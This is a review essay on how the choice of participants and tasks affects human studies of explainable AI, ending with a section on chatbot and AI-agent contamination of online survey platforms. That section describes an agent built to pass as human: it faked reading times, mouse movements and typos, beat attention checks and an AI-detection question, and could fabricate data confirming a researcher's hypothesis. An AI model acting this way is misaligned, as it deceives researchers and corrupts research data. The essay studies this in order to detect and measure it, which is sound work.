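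Experts in this study tended to reward explanations that highlighted what a doctor would look at. This is worrying because such explanations can still misrepresent what the model used. One doctor called the heatmap "more important than any F value stats" (the F value was the faithfulness score). However, the models were imaginary, and participants classified each image themselves before they saw the explanation. The study therefore shows what makes a model look trustworthy to experts, but not whether its help would improve their decisions.

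### Knowing AI

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 MTurk workers who said they knew nothing about programming or AI. Participants watched three robots cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabelled numbers. These were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was, but participants did not know this.

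Participants ranked three robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and how much they deserved another chance after failing. The robot that gave reasons came first overall, and AI students and MTurk workers did not differ significantly in how highly they ranked it. The students had about 2.2 times the MTurk workers' odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that gave numbers, and about half their odds of giving one to the robot that made plain announcements. On intelligence, the students ranked the robot that gave numbers above the one that made announcements, while the MTurk workers had no clear preference among the three.

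Since the numbers had no labels, even AI students could not tell which number belonged to which move. Their preference seems to reflect a general respect for numbers more than a benefit from understanding them. Because the robots behaved identically, no ranking could be more correct than another, so the experiment can only show a difference in impressions.

The AI students also came from one university and the comparison group from MTurk. Ehsan and colleagues checked that the groups were similar in age and education, but they may have differed in other ways, such as their experience of taking part in experiments. Students from the same university who had never studied AI would have made a cleaner comparison.

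*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) tested how well 231 participants recruited from MTurk could predict a model. Participants watched clips of a simulated self-driving car on a motorway and made four predictions about its next moves, then repeated them with a description of the car's rules. Each participant received the rules as a decision tree (a diagram of yes/no questions), a short computer program, or one of two written versions, one of which was laid out to be easier to read.

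The main score measured improvement and took confidence into account:

*score = sum of (confidence × correctness) with the rules − the same sum without them*

Correctness is +1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0.2 to 1. With four predictions, the score can range from −8 to +8. The tree improved scores by 2.5 points more than the easier written version did, and the program by 1.4 points more.

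Experience with computer science changed these differences. Among participants with little experience, the written version did better by 2.2 points relative to the tree and 1.4 points relative to the program. The researchers tested this difference in gain directly.

They do not say whether the order of the formats also changed, but the tree and the text probably did not switch places. About 80% of the participants had no computer science experience, so if 2.5 points is the tree's average lead over the text, most of that lead must have come from this group. If it is the lead among experienced participants only, subtracting 2.2 points still leaves the tree slightly ahead.

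The small number of experienced participants is a bigger concern. Only 46 reported any experience, or about 12 for each of the four formats, so a few people who predicted unusually well or badly could have had a large influence on the result. Participants also rated their own experience.

Overall, participants rated the easier written version as more useful than the tree, although they predicted the car's behavior better with the tree. Those with more computer science experience saw less advantage in text over programs. A team that asked inexperienced participants which format they liked would therefore choose text, even though testing their predictions would probably lead it to choose the tree.

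### Looking inside a network

Borowski and colleagues expected AI expertise to help people understand the individual units of a neural network. In a second experiment with 23 people, they compared lay participants with people who knew about image-processing networks, some of whom had worked with neuron visualisations. Participants again saw either photographs or synthetic images that strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two photographs also activated it strongly.

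Experts and non-experts did not differ significantly in performance (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images. The most informative display showed nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. With this display, participants were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images.

Equal scores are better evidence here than in most studies that experts and non-experts gained about the same amount, because both groups probably started at about 50%. Without example images, people in the first experiment could do little better than guess. Experts presumably could not either, since nothing in the two photographs indicates which unit the question is about.

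However, a sample of 23 people is too small to rule out a moderate difference. The published error bars suggest that individual scores with synthetic images had a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between them would be around 8 points. That is sizeable, though less than half the 19-point gap between photographs and synthetic images.

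Some of the same researchers later cited this result in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* as a reason to recruit on MTurk. As further support, they repeated the main laboratory comparison on MTurk and again found that photographs beat synthetic images.

In the new task, participants had to say which of two covered patches would leave a unit more active. Some of the 323 MTurk workers were not included in the final analysis. The rest scored 60% without example images and 66% or 67% with any of four kinds of example image. Always choosing the picture in which the main object was still visible would score 63%.

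The two lead researchers did the whole task themselves to check that the crowdworkers were not just careless. They scored about the same with every kind of image, and did only 1% to 6% better than the crowdworkers in each condition, including the one without example images. Their gain from the example images therefore differed from the crowdworkers' by at most about 5 points.

The scores of the two people who designed the experiment are best read as an estimate of how well anyone could do, not as results from a sample of AI experts. They still suggest that the weak results came from the explanations rather than the choice of participants. If people who know the task thoroughly gain little from the images, recruiting more knowledgeable participants is unlikely to improve the results.

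Knowledge of neural networks may not matter much here because the task is mainly visual. Participants look for something that several pictures share, such as a striped texture, and then look for it in a new picture. The result may not extend to units that respond to chemical formulas or legal language, because a person has to understand that material to notice what the examples share.

### Does the best explanation depend on the user?

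The table below sorts the experiments by the three kinds of difference. "Not measured" means that the design could not show such a difference.

| Study | Level | Gain | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Boyd-Graber | Experts more accurate | Experts less affected by help; difference not tested | Different best aid; difference not tested |
| Ford and Keane | Far more errors found in familiar material | Not measured | Not measured |
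| Nourani and colleagues | Novices overestimated accuracy | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists more accurate | No clear difference | Not measured |
| Han and colleagues | Not measured (ratings only) | Not measured | Relevant highlights mattered more to experts' trust |
| Ehsan and colleagues | Not measured (ratings only) | Not measured | Same favourite, different order below it |
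| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Not reported | Experience changed the relative gain from formats | Tree probably ahead of text in both groups |
| Borowski and colleagues | No clear difference | Probably similar | Same order |
| *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* | Authors slightly more accurate | Similar, within about 5 points | No clear winner in either group |

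Researchers arguably worry too much about who takes part. When an experiment found a clear favourite, it was usually the same for experts and non-experts. A team would have chosen photographs over synthetic images, or reasons over bare numbers, whichever group it had tested. The main exception is the quiz study, where the groups also differed in competition, prizes and practice. Even there, highlights and evidence each helped both groups. The overall pattern fits the pooled results, in which experts and non-experts did equally well with AI on average.

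User characteristics that seem important in theory can also turn out not to be. Tambwekar and Gombolay found that whether participants said they learned better from pictures or words had no significant influence on their predictions or ratings, though it seems highly relevant to a choice between diagrams and text.

But the studies that found the smallest differences between groups used tasks that required little specialist knowledge. The differences are much larger when participants have to notice that a model is wrong. People missed most of a model's errors in a script they could not read, and novices trusted an insect classifier that was wrong more than half the time. Although crowdworkers can stand in for AI experts in matching photographs, there is little reason to think they can replace radiologists in a study that requires catching bad diagnoses.

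It is still unclear how much explanations contribute to that gap, because the two studies that show it most clearly had no condition without explanations. Ford and Keane could easily have measured how much the similar images helped in each script by having half their participants check the digits without them. Adding a group of Kannada readers could also have shown whether the images help more when people can already read the digits or when they have only the images to rely on.

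## Experiments with professionals at their own work

Researchers who test an explanation on the people who will use it avoid the question of whether crowdworkers are a fair substitute, but they can still get misleading results if they change the task. In fraud detection, two experiments tested the same explanation methods on the same three analysts and reached different conclusions.

### Three fraud analysts, two experiments

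The analysts reviewed online purchases for a large retailer. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored each purchase for risk. The system automatically approved 82% of purchases and rejected 3%. The model was unsure about most of the purchases that reached the analysts.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiment. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score. The explanations came from three methods: LIME, SHAP (which divides the score among the features using a formula from game theory) and TreeInterpreter (which works only on tree-based models).

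Jesus and colleagues picked the purchases so that half were fraudulent. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. Explanations therefore seemed to restore much of the accuracy lost with the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this recovery as statistically significant, but it was not significant in the original analysis.

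For the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues brought the task closer to the analysts' job. They restored the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate doubtful purchases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. There were 500 purchases in each of seven conditions, compared with 200 or 300 before. They also measured mistakes in money:

*percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue from perfect decisions*

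Suppose a purchase is worth *v* dollars. Approving a fraud costs 3*v*, which includes penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate customer costs 0.8*v*, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale (0.5*v*) and a 10% chance of losing future business worth 3*v* (0.3*v*). A legitimate purchase that goes through earns 4*v*, including future business. Escalated purchases count as correct but add ten minutes to the decision time.

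For example, suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst who blocks ten legitimate customers and approves eight frauds loses 10 × $80 + 8 × $300 = $3,200, a regret of 9.4%. An analyst who approves everything loses 15 × $300 = $4,500, a regret of 13.2%. The second analyst loses more money but has higher accuracy, at 85% compared with 82%.

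| What analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
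| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score made the analysts much faster, mostly because they escalated fewer purchases. Adding explanations did not significantly change regret or accuracy, but analysts took significantly longer with SHAP and TreeInterpreter. LIME had the best accuracy but the worst regret. These differences could be due to chance, but they show that changing the measure can reverse a ranking.

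The result is less conclusive for missed frauds, which are the most expensive mistakes, because 500 purchases at a 15% fraud rate include only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught a smaller share of the frauds with the three real explanations than with the score alone. The difference was about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the explanations might have made no difference or done considerable harm.

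The slowdown may also be smaller in everyday use. In interviews, the analysts described the experiment as similar to their normal work, but at least some checked the listed features against the transaction data, which they might not have time to do on a normal day. The conditions ran one after another, so the analysts may also have learned to ignore explanations by the end.

### Placebo explanations

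The last two rows of the table show placebo explanations, which look like real ones but contain no useful account of the model. One listed randomly chosen features, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the purchase time or whether the price contained a 4.

Any extra panel on the screen might improve people's decisions, whatever it contains, by making them slow down and think. If real explanations and placebos both improved decisions by the same amount over the score alone, the improvement would not be due to the explanations' content. In this experiment neither kind helped, and regret was slightly lower with random features than with any real explanation.

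Placebos work best in medicine when patients cannot tell them from the real drug, but the fraud analysts could tell the random or irrelevant explanations from the real ones. With these placebos, they rated the quality of the information much lower and were less confident in their decisions. If the real explanations had done better, part of the advantage could have come from the analysts' trust in them. A more convincing placebo would list plausible features that had not affected the score.

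### Where the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the changes in design. The published figures allow a partial check. Jesus and colleagues report how many frauds the analysts caught and how many legitimate purchases they blocked, so one can calculate what their accuracy would have been with 15% fraud, assuming that they made decisions in the same way:

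*accuracy = 0.15 × share of frauds caught + 0.85 × share of legitimate purchases approved*

| What analysts saw | First experiment, 50% fraud | First experiment, recalculated for 15% fraud | Second experiment, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
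| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

The analysts did better with the data alone than with any explanation when the fraud rate was 50%, but the same decisions would make every explanation look better than the data alone if the rate were 15%.

It does not account for the apparent benefit of explanations over the score alone, which remains after the recalculation. Most of the disagreement between the experiments is in the score-only condition, where the recalculated results are 10 points lower than those of the second experiment. In the other four conditions, they are within 3 points.

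Explanations therefore looked useful in the first experiment largely because the analysts did so badly without them, on just 200 purchases, which may have been chance. The unfamiliar fraud rate could also have confused the analysts, but that would probably have affected all the conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered. Their experiment does show that using real analysts, real purchases and a working model was not enough to make the first result reliable.

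### Factory workers and radiologists

Explanations helped professionals in both experiments of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked photographs of circuit boards for defects, and American radiologists checked chest X-rays for lung lesions. Senoner and colleagues randomly assigned each person to see either an AI score alone or the same score with a heatmap of suspicious areas. Comparing the two groups therefore isolates the effect of the heatmap from that of the AI's prediction.

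| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| People with score only | 22 | 61 |
| People with score and heatmap | 26 | 52 |
| Images | 200, of which 28 showed defects | 50, of which 7 showed lesions |
| Balanced accuracy, AI alone | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Balanced accuracy, score only | 88.6% | 79.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, score and heatmap | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| Explanation effect (95% confidence interval) | +7.7 points (3.3 to 12.0) | +4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3) |

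Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of problem images that people flagged and the share of normal images that they passed. Factory workers with heatmaps found 93% of the defects, and those without found 82%. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, and their balanced accuracy improved with heatmaps because they raised fewer false alarms. The heatmaps did not slow either group down.

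The two groups seem to have improved for different reasons. With heatmaps, factory workers were better at telling good advice from bad. They agreed with the AI more often when it was right (98.6%, versus 93.5% without them) and less often when it was wrong (3.1% versus 13.6%). Radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the AI more often both when it was right (82.1% versus 72.4%) and when it was wrong (49.2% versus 42.3%), so much of their improvement could have come from deferring to an AI that was usually right.

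The evidence on wrong advice is limited because the AI made only five mistakes in each set of images. Adding more radiologists would show more precisely how they respond to those five X-rays, but would reveal little about how they respond to other AI mistakes. Neither experiment included a placebo heatmap, so some of the benefit might have come from having any part of the image highlighted.

### Why explanations helped in one setting and not the other

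The most plausible reason is that a heatmap is easy to check. If it highlights an empty spot on a circuit board, the worker can compare that spot with a picture of a faultless board and see that a component is missing. But an analyst given a list of features pointing to fraud still has to look through the customer's history, and even then it may be unclear whether the customer is a thief.

Heatmaps also save people from searching the whole image, which was valuable to factory workers who had about ten seconds per board. The fraud analysts instead got more to read on an already full screen, and one suggested putting all the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling.

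The AI was also more useful in the factory, where it classified 195 of the 200 images correctly. The fraud analysts mainly saw purchases on which the model was uncertain, so they had less to gain from following it more closely.

Differences in design may also have contributed. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects and lesions were more common in their experiments than in everyday work, but argue that this hardly matters because both groups saw the same images. The comparison is fair for those images, but the benefit could differ when defects are rare and people stop expecting them. Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to problem images and normal ones, regardless of how serious each kind of mistake is.

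A good test would highlight something the fraud analysts could verify at a glance, such as a mismatch between the billing address and the customer's location, and compare this with a placebo that highlights an unimportant detail. If only the real highlights clearly improved the analysts' performance, that would support the idea that explanations help when people can check them.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, found that explanations and displays of uncertainty also had both positive and negative effects. People did better with AI than without it in 76 of 87 comparisons, but this is weak evidence for explanations because the improvement includes the benefit of the prediction itself.

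#### The same task with crowdworkers

Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory experiment on MTurk, with 288 people in the two conditions compared here. Heatmaps raised participants' balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 87.6%, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding, compared with 7.7 points for the factory workers. The 1.4-point difference between these gains has a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +7 points, so the two groups may have benefited equally.

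A team that tested crowdworkers instead of factory workers would have made the same decision about adding heatmaps. But it would have underestimated how well the system would perform, because crowdworkers with heatmaps did slightly worse than factory workers without them. The researchers chose circuit boards for this test because anyone can compare a board with a picture of a faultless one. They did not try it with X-rays, because healthy lungs vary too much for lay participants to make such a comparison.

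### What three experts can show

Each factory worker or radiologist contributed one score to the analysis, so the confidence intervals reflect differences between people. In the fraud experiments, the unit of analysis was the purchase. Each condition had 500 purchases, but only three people made the decisions.

Suppose that the explanation effect varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 5 points. One analyst might gain 6 points from an explanation while another loses 4. If researchers want to estimate the average effect for fraud analysts in general, the standard error of their estimate is

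*√(5² ÷ number of analysts + case error²)*

where the case error comes from the limited number of purchases. With three analysts and no case error at all, the standard error is √(25 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.9 points. With 500 purchases per condition and an accuracy of about 82%, the case error is about 2.4 points and the standard error is 3.8. Ten times as many purchases would reduce it only to 3.0.

The margin of error is larger than these figures suggest, because three people also give a very poor estimate of how much analysts vary. The table assumes that researchers have unlimited cases and that the standard deviation they estimate from their own sample happens to be 5 points.

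| Analysts | Smallest possible standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 points | ±12.4 points |
| 10 | 1.6 points | ±3.6 points |
| 25 | 1.0 point | ±2.1 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 point |

The 5-point figure is hypothetical, but there are signs that the analysts responded differently from one another. In the interviews, one said they stopped using explanations that made no sense, and another said they read them carefully and double-checked them. Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted for differences in the analysts' speed and accuracy, but this does not show how much the effect of explanations varies between analysts.

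The limitation matters less to a company deciding only whether to show explanations to these three analysts, who were the only ones available for this system. The company does not need to generalise to anyone else, so the data are good evidence for its decision, and including more purchases does strengthen them. They are still weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

Small samples of experts are still common. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested an explainable model in three stages with ten sonographers, who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The study focused on how trust, reliance and performance vary between clinicians, which is a sensible use of a small group. Studies this small should report each participant's results so that readers can see whether the average describes most participants.

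### Replacing the real decision with a simpler task

Human-grounded studies usually differ from real use in both the people and the task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) changed the task but kept the same type of participant in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

MTurk workers saw photographs of meals and explanations from a simulated AI that classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. A group of 183 people did a simplified task, predicting the AI's answer. Another 102 made the real decision, judging the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and explanations.

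| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Simplified task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real decision: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

A team using only the simplified task would have concluded that the two explanations worked equally well. In the real decision, people were much better at rejecting wrong advice when they saw similar meals than when they saw the ingredient list. They still preferred the ingredient list, so choosing an explanation by preference would have led to more overreliance.

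Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to how much attention people paid to the explanations. Predicting an AI's answer is hard without studying its explanation, but someone judging a meal can ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up fits this account. Eleven people made the real decision while thinking aloud, which probably made them think harder about the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the simplified task. However, the eleven were mainly graduate students, which may partly explain the change.

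The experiment shows that lay participants can give contradictory answers when researchers change the task. A simplified task run with radiologists could mislead in the same way. But the experiment tested only one pair of explanations, and the two main groups also received different pay, so it does not show that simplified tasks always fail.

An alternative is to study a decision with the same structure in a subject that more people understand. Missouri S&T's *Translating Human Subjects Research Across Domains* describes this approach for an AI system that will help surgeons and coordinators match donated kidneys to patients. These professionals have little time for experiments, so the researchers first test explanations on people choosing houses. Both decisions involve weighing a table of facts about the kidney or house against a particular person's needs, and knowledgeable people can reasonably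 disagree about both. The researchers rejected sports betting because its outcomes are too random.

A house-buying task lets participants use their own knowledge to question the AI, unlike a task where they predict its output. But an explanation that works well for house buyers may work poorly for surgeons. The planned transplant trial could test this by including both the explanation that did best with house buyers and one that did badly. Testing only the best one would not show whether surgeons would rank them the same way.

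## Online platforms and answers written by AI

Researchers who run experiments with crowdworkers assume that participants studied the explanation and answered the questions themselves. They cannot see who is answering, so they rely on the platform to supply real people and on those people not to use a chatbot to answer. Platforms differ greatly in how many of their participants are real people and in how many of those people use chatbots.

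### How platforms recruit and vet people

Amazon opened MTurk in 2005. Employers posted surveys, image labelling and other tasks on the site, and workers picked the ones they wanted. Kauffman (2026), who relied on MTurk as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people had signed up at one time. MTurk had fewer built-in quality controls than its younger competitors. In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close the site permanently on 30 September (TechRadar, *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*).

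Prolific and CloudResearch Connect recruit and vet their own members. Prolific has about 200,000 active users, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company verifies people's identities and runs more than 50 other checks before they can join studies. CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie, then monitors devices, typing and mouse movements. A survey marketplace instead passes a study on to many separate panels, so the company that sells the responses may know little about the people who give them.

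Identity checks make it harder to run fake accounts, but they do not stop a verified person from opening ChatGPT in another tab.

Many researchers also filter participants by approval rate, the share of a person's past submissions that researchers approved rather than rejected. A typical filter admits only people with a rate above 98%. This does little, because researchers approve almost everything. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers on Prolific approved 99.7% of submissions without visible help from ChatGPT and 99.6% of those with it. Someone who used ChatGPT for every task could therefore expect to stay well above 98%. Even when the instructions clearly prohibited AI, researchers approved all 60 of the assisted submissions they had ruled on.

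### Careless people, fraudsters, bots and agents

Bad data can come from at least five sources:

- Careless people. They are eligible and real but stop paying attention. The psychologist Justin Sulik expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.
- Organised human fraud. People in one country pose as residents of another, or run several accounts, to earn money from surveys.
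- Scripted bots. These simple programs fill in forms without processing what the questions mean.
- AI-assisted responses. A human participant gets some or all of the answers from a language model.
- Autonomous AI agents. A program built on a language model reads and completes the whole survey.

It is easy to mistake inattentive people for bots. In 2022, two researchers concluded that only 14 of their 529 MTurk respondents were valid human participants. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, replied that the pair's data collection method had produced unusually poor responses. The pair had skipped the usual quality filters and treated failed attention checks as a sign of bots, although people fail them too.

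Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues looked for the people behind such accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how they showed pictures of everyday objects to MTurk workers with a record of poor data. When an object had different names in American and Indian English, 96% of these workers used the Indian one, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. Video interviews confirmed that the workers were people, and the team found Facebook posts offering MTurk accounts for sale.

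Someone who clicks at random answers no better with an explanation than without one, which pulls the measured effect of explanations towards zero. But a participant who uses a chatbot may answer very well, which can move the measured effect in either direction.

### How common are AI agents?

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent to answer surveys using o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. He gave it a 500-word prompt, a demographic profile and a memory of its earlier answers. The agent imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

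Westwood also found that an agent could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that confirmed it. This is especially worrying for tests of explanations, because the hypothesis is usually obvious.

But this was a capability test in which Westwood's agent took his own survey. It did not have to open a platform account, pass an identity check or build up a normal history. Westwood acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure of how often agents take real surveys.

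In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and ran an automated check for AI agents. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas real chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

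In testing, the check flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by people. With samples of that size, the true rates of missed agents and false alarms could each still be about 2.4%, so if the check flags 1% of surveys, all of those could be false alarms. A bigger limitation is that the 125 surveys came from only five agents: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and one built by Prolific. The study is good evidence that agents like these were rare outside MTurk, but weaker evidence about agents designed to evade detection.

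Gordon and colleagues found that the quality of human responses was highest on platforms with their own panels, lower on hybrid networks and lowest on marketplaces. The gap was several times larger than the effect of agents or AI assistance. Panels also cost the least per usable response, despite their higher prices. In an earlier comparison, *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) similarly found that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks and follow instructions than those from MTurk, the survey company Qualtrics or an undergraduate pool.

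Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, got higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed their tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The Association for Psychological Science gives the rates as 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk. If every agent fails the tests and online participants fail as often as people tested in person, then

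*failure rate = agents' share + 0.024 × (1 − agents' share)*

which puts agents at about 4% on Prolific, 8% on CloudResearch and 39% on MTurk. These are probably overestimates, because people are likely to be more careful in front of a researcher than at home. The formula counts any extra human carelessness online as agents.

A third study gives a rough upper limit on the share of Prolific respondents who are AI agents. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with AI agents and people in a laboratory. In one check, respondents had to type four numbers shown in a short video. According to the results cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific respondents passed, compared with only 17% of agents. Even if every human passed, agents could make up at most 2.4% of the sample (0.02 ÷ 0.83), assuming that agents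 on Prolific are no better at the check than those tested.

On this evidence, agents were a small problem on Prolific when the researchers collected their data, but that could change quickly. CloudResearch at first found no autonomous agents on its platforms, but Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived*, a post on the company's blog, that it has since detected some. They account for less than 0.1% of traffic, and a few are highly sophisticated.

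### People who consult a chatbot

AI-assisted responses are more common. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded typing, copying and pasting, and flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted to using AI.

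In the same five-minute survey, with the same 98% approval filter, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk were flagged for AI use. Each group had only about 50 people, so the margins are wide (roughly 3% to 19% on Prolific and 71% to 91% on MTurk), but sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so much of the AI use on MTurk may have come from organised fraud.

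Suspected AI users did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67.4% correct, compared with 90.9% for everyone else), although the leading chatbots all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Fluent writing therefore does not show that a participant's other answers are sound. Suspected AI users also took, if anything, longer than others, so a normal completion time does not show it either.

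Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, found a similar result on Prolific with a larger sample. They compared keystrokes with submitted text for 928 participants between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this.

The newest and largest measurement is much lower. Sehgal and colleagues asked 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories and Prolific records, then matched the two by time. ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer in 1.0% of the 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026, and the rate did not detectably rise over the period. Most of these workers (68%) had submitted such an answer at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

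| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as agents or bots | 11–16% | At most 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Participants who failed tests for AI | 40% | 6% (Prolific), 10% (CloudResearch) |
| Xu and Malkin | Participants suspected of AI-written answers | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Asher and colleagues | Participants with text they had not typed | Not tested | About 9% (Prolific) |
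| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | Not tested | 1.0% (Prolific) |

Differences in method help explain why the last three rows disagree. Sehgal and colleagues averaged over every kind of study, including many with nothing to write, while the other two teams looked at studies with open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues also tracked only ChatGPT use, although 76.5% of their participants used another AI service more than once a month. The other teams' methods may also have counted a few people who wrote their own answers in another program. Choosing weekly ChatGPT users, however, probably raised Sehgal and colleagues' figure.

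Crude measures of AI use can give far higher numbers. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot had copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some had clearly used a chatbot. One answer in the team's studies read "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But a single copy or paste is weak evidence of AI use, and nearly a third of Xu and Malkin's participants also copied or pasted something.

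For an interpretability study on Prolific, 1% is probably too low an estimate of AI assistance. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more likely in longer and better-paid tasks, and tasks that ask participants to predict a model's output from a page of explanations are often long and well paid.

### The dispute over real-world contamination

Westwood declined an invitation to work on the study by Gordon and colleagues. According to Retraction Watch, he objects that Prolific paid for the study and has a financial stake in the result. He also points out that nobody outside the company can verify the findings because Prolific has not given external researchers access to its detection tool.

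Gordon and one coauthor have a financial interest because they work for Prolific, and a third author used to advise the company. The others are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them. Prolific also promises customers that its participants are human, and offers them twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an AI agent.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood fails to distinguish three things: people who use AI for help, agents that complete a survey from a link, and agents that remain in a managed panel with no human involvement. They say he demonstrated the second, but his warnings depend on the third. They also object that he has not released his code, and that a follow-up he wrote with Samuel Frederick reported a rate of AI contamination without giving the survey questions or the method of analysis.

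Gordon is also an author of this reply, and Rothschild is the former adviser to Prolific. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. Westwood has a professional stake as an academic, since he is defending a prominent paper with a dramatic title.

Westwood showed that an agent can pass the usual checks, but did not show how many do. Gordon and colleagues counted the agents that their tool could detect, and outsiders cannot test what it misses. Withholding the code and the tool may prevent misuse, but readers then have to take both results on trust. Lin (2026) notes in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that no independent team has tested the platforms' defences against determined attackers. With a platform's permission, an outside group could build agents, try to get them into a real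 panel, and publish the share that got through.

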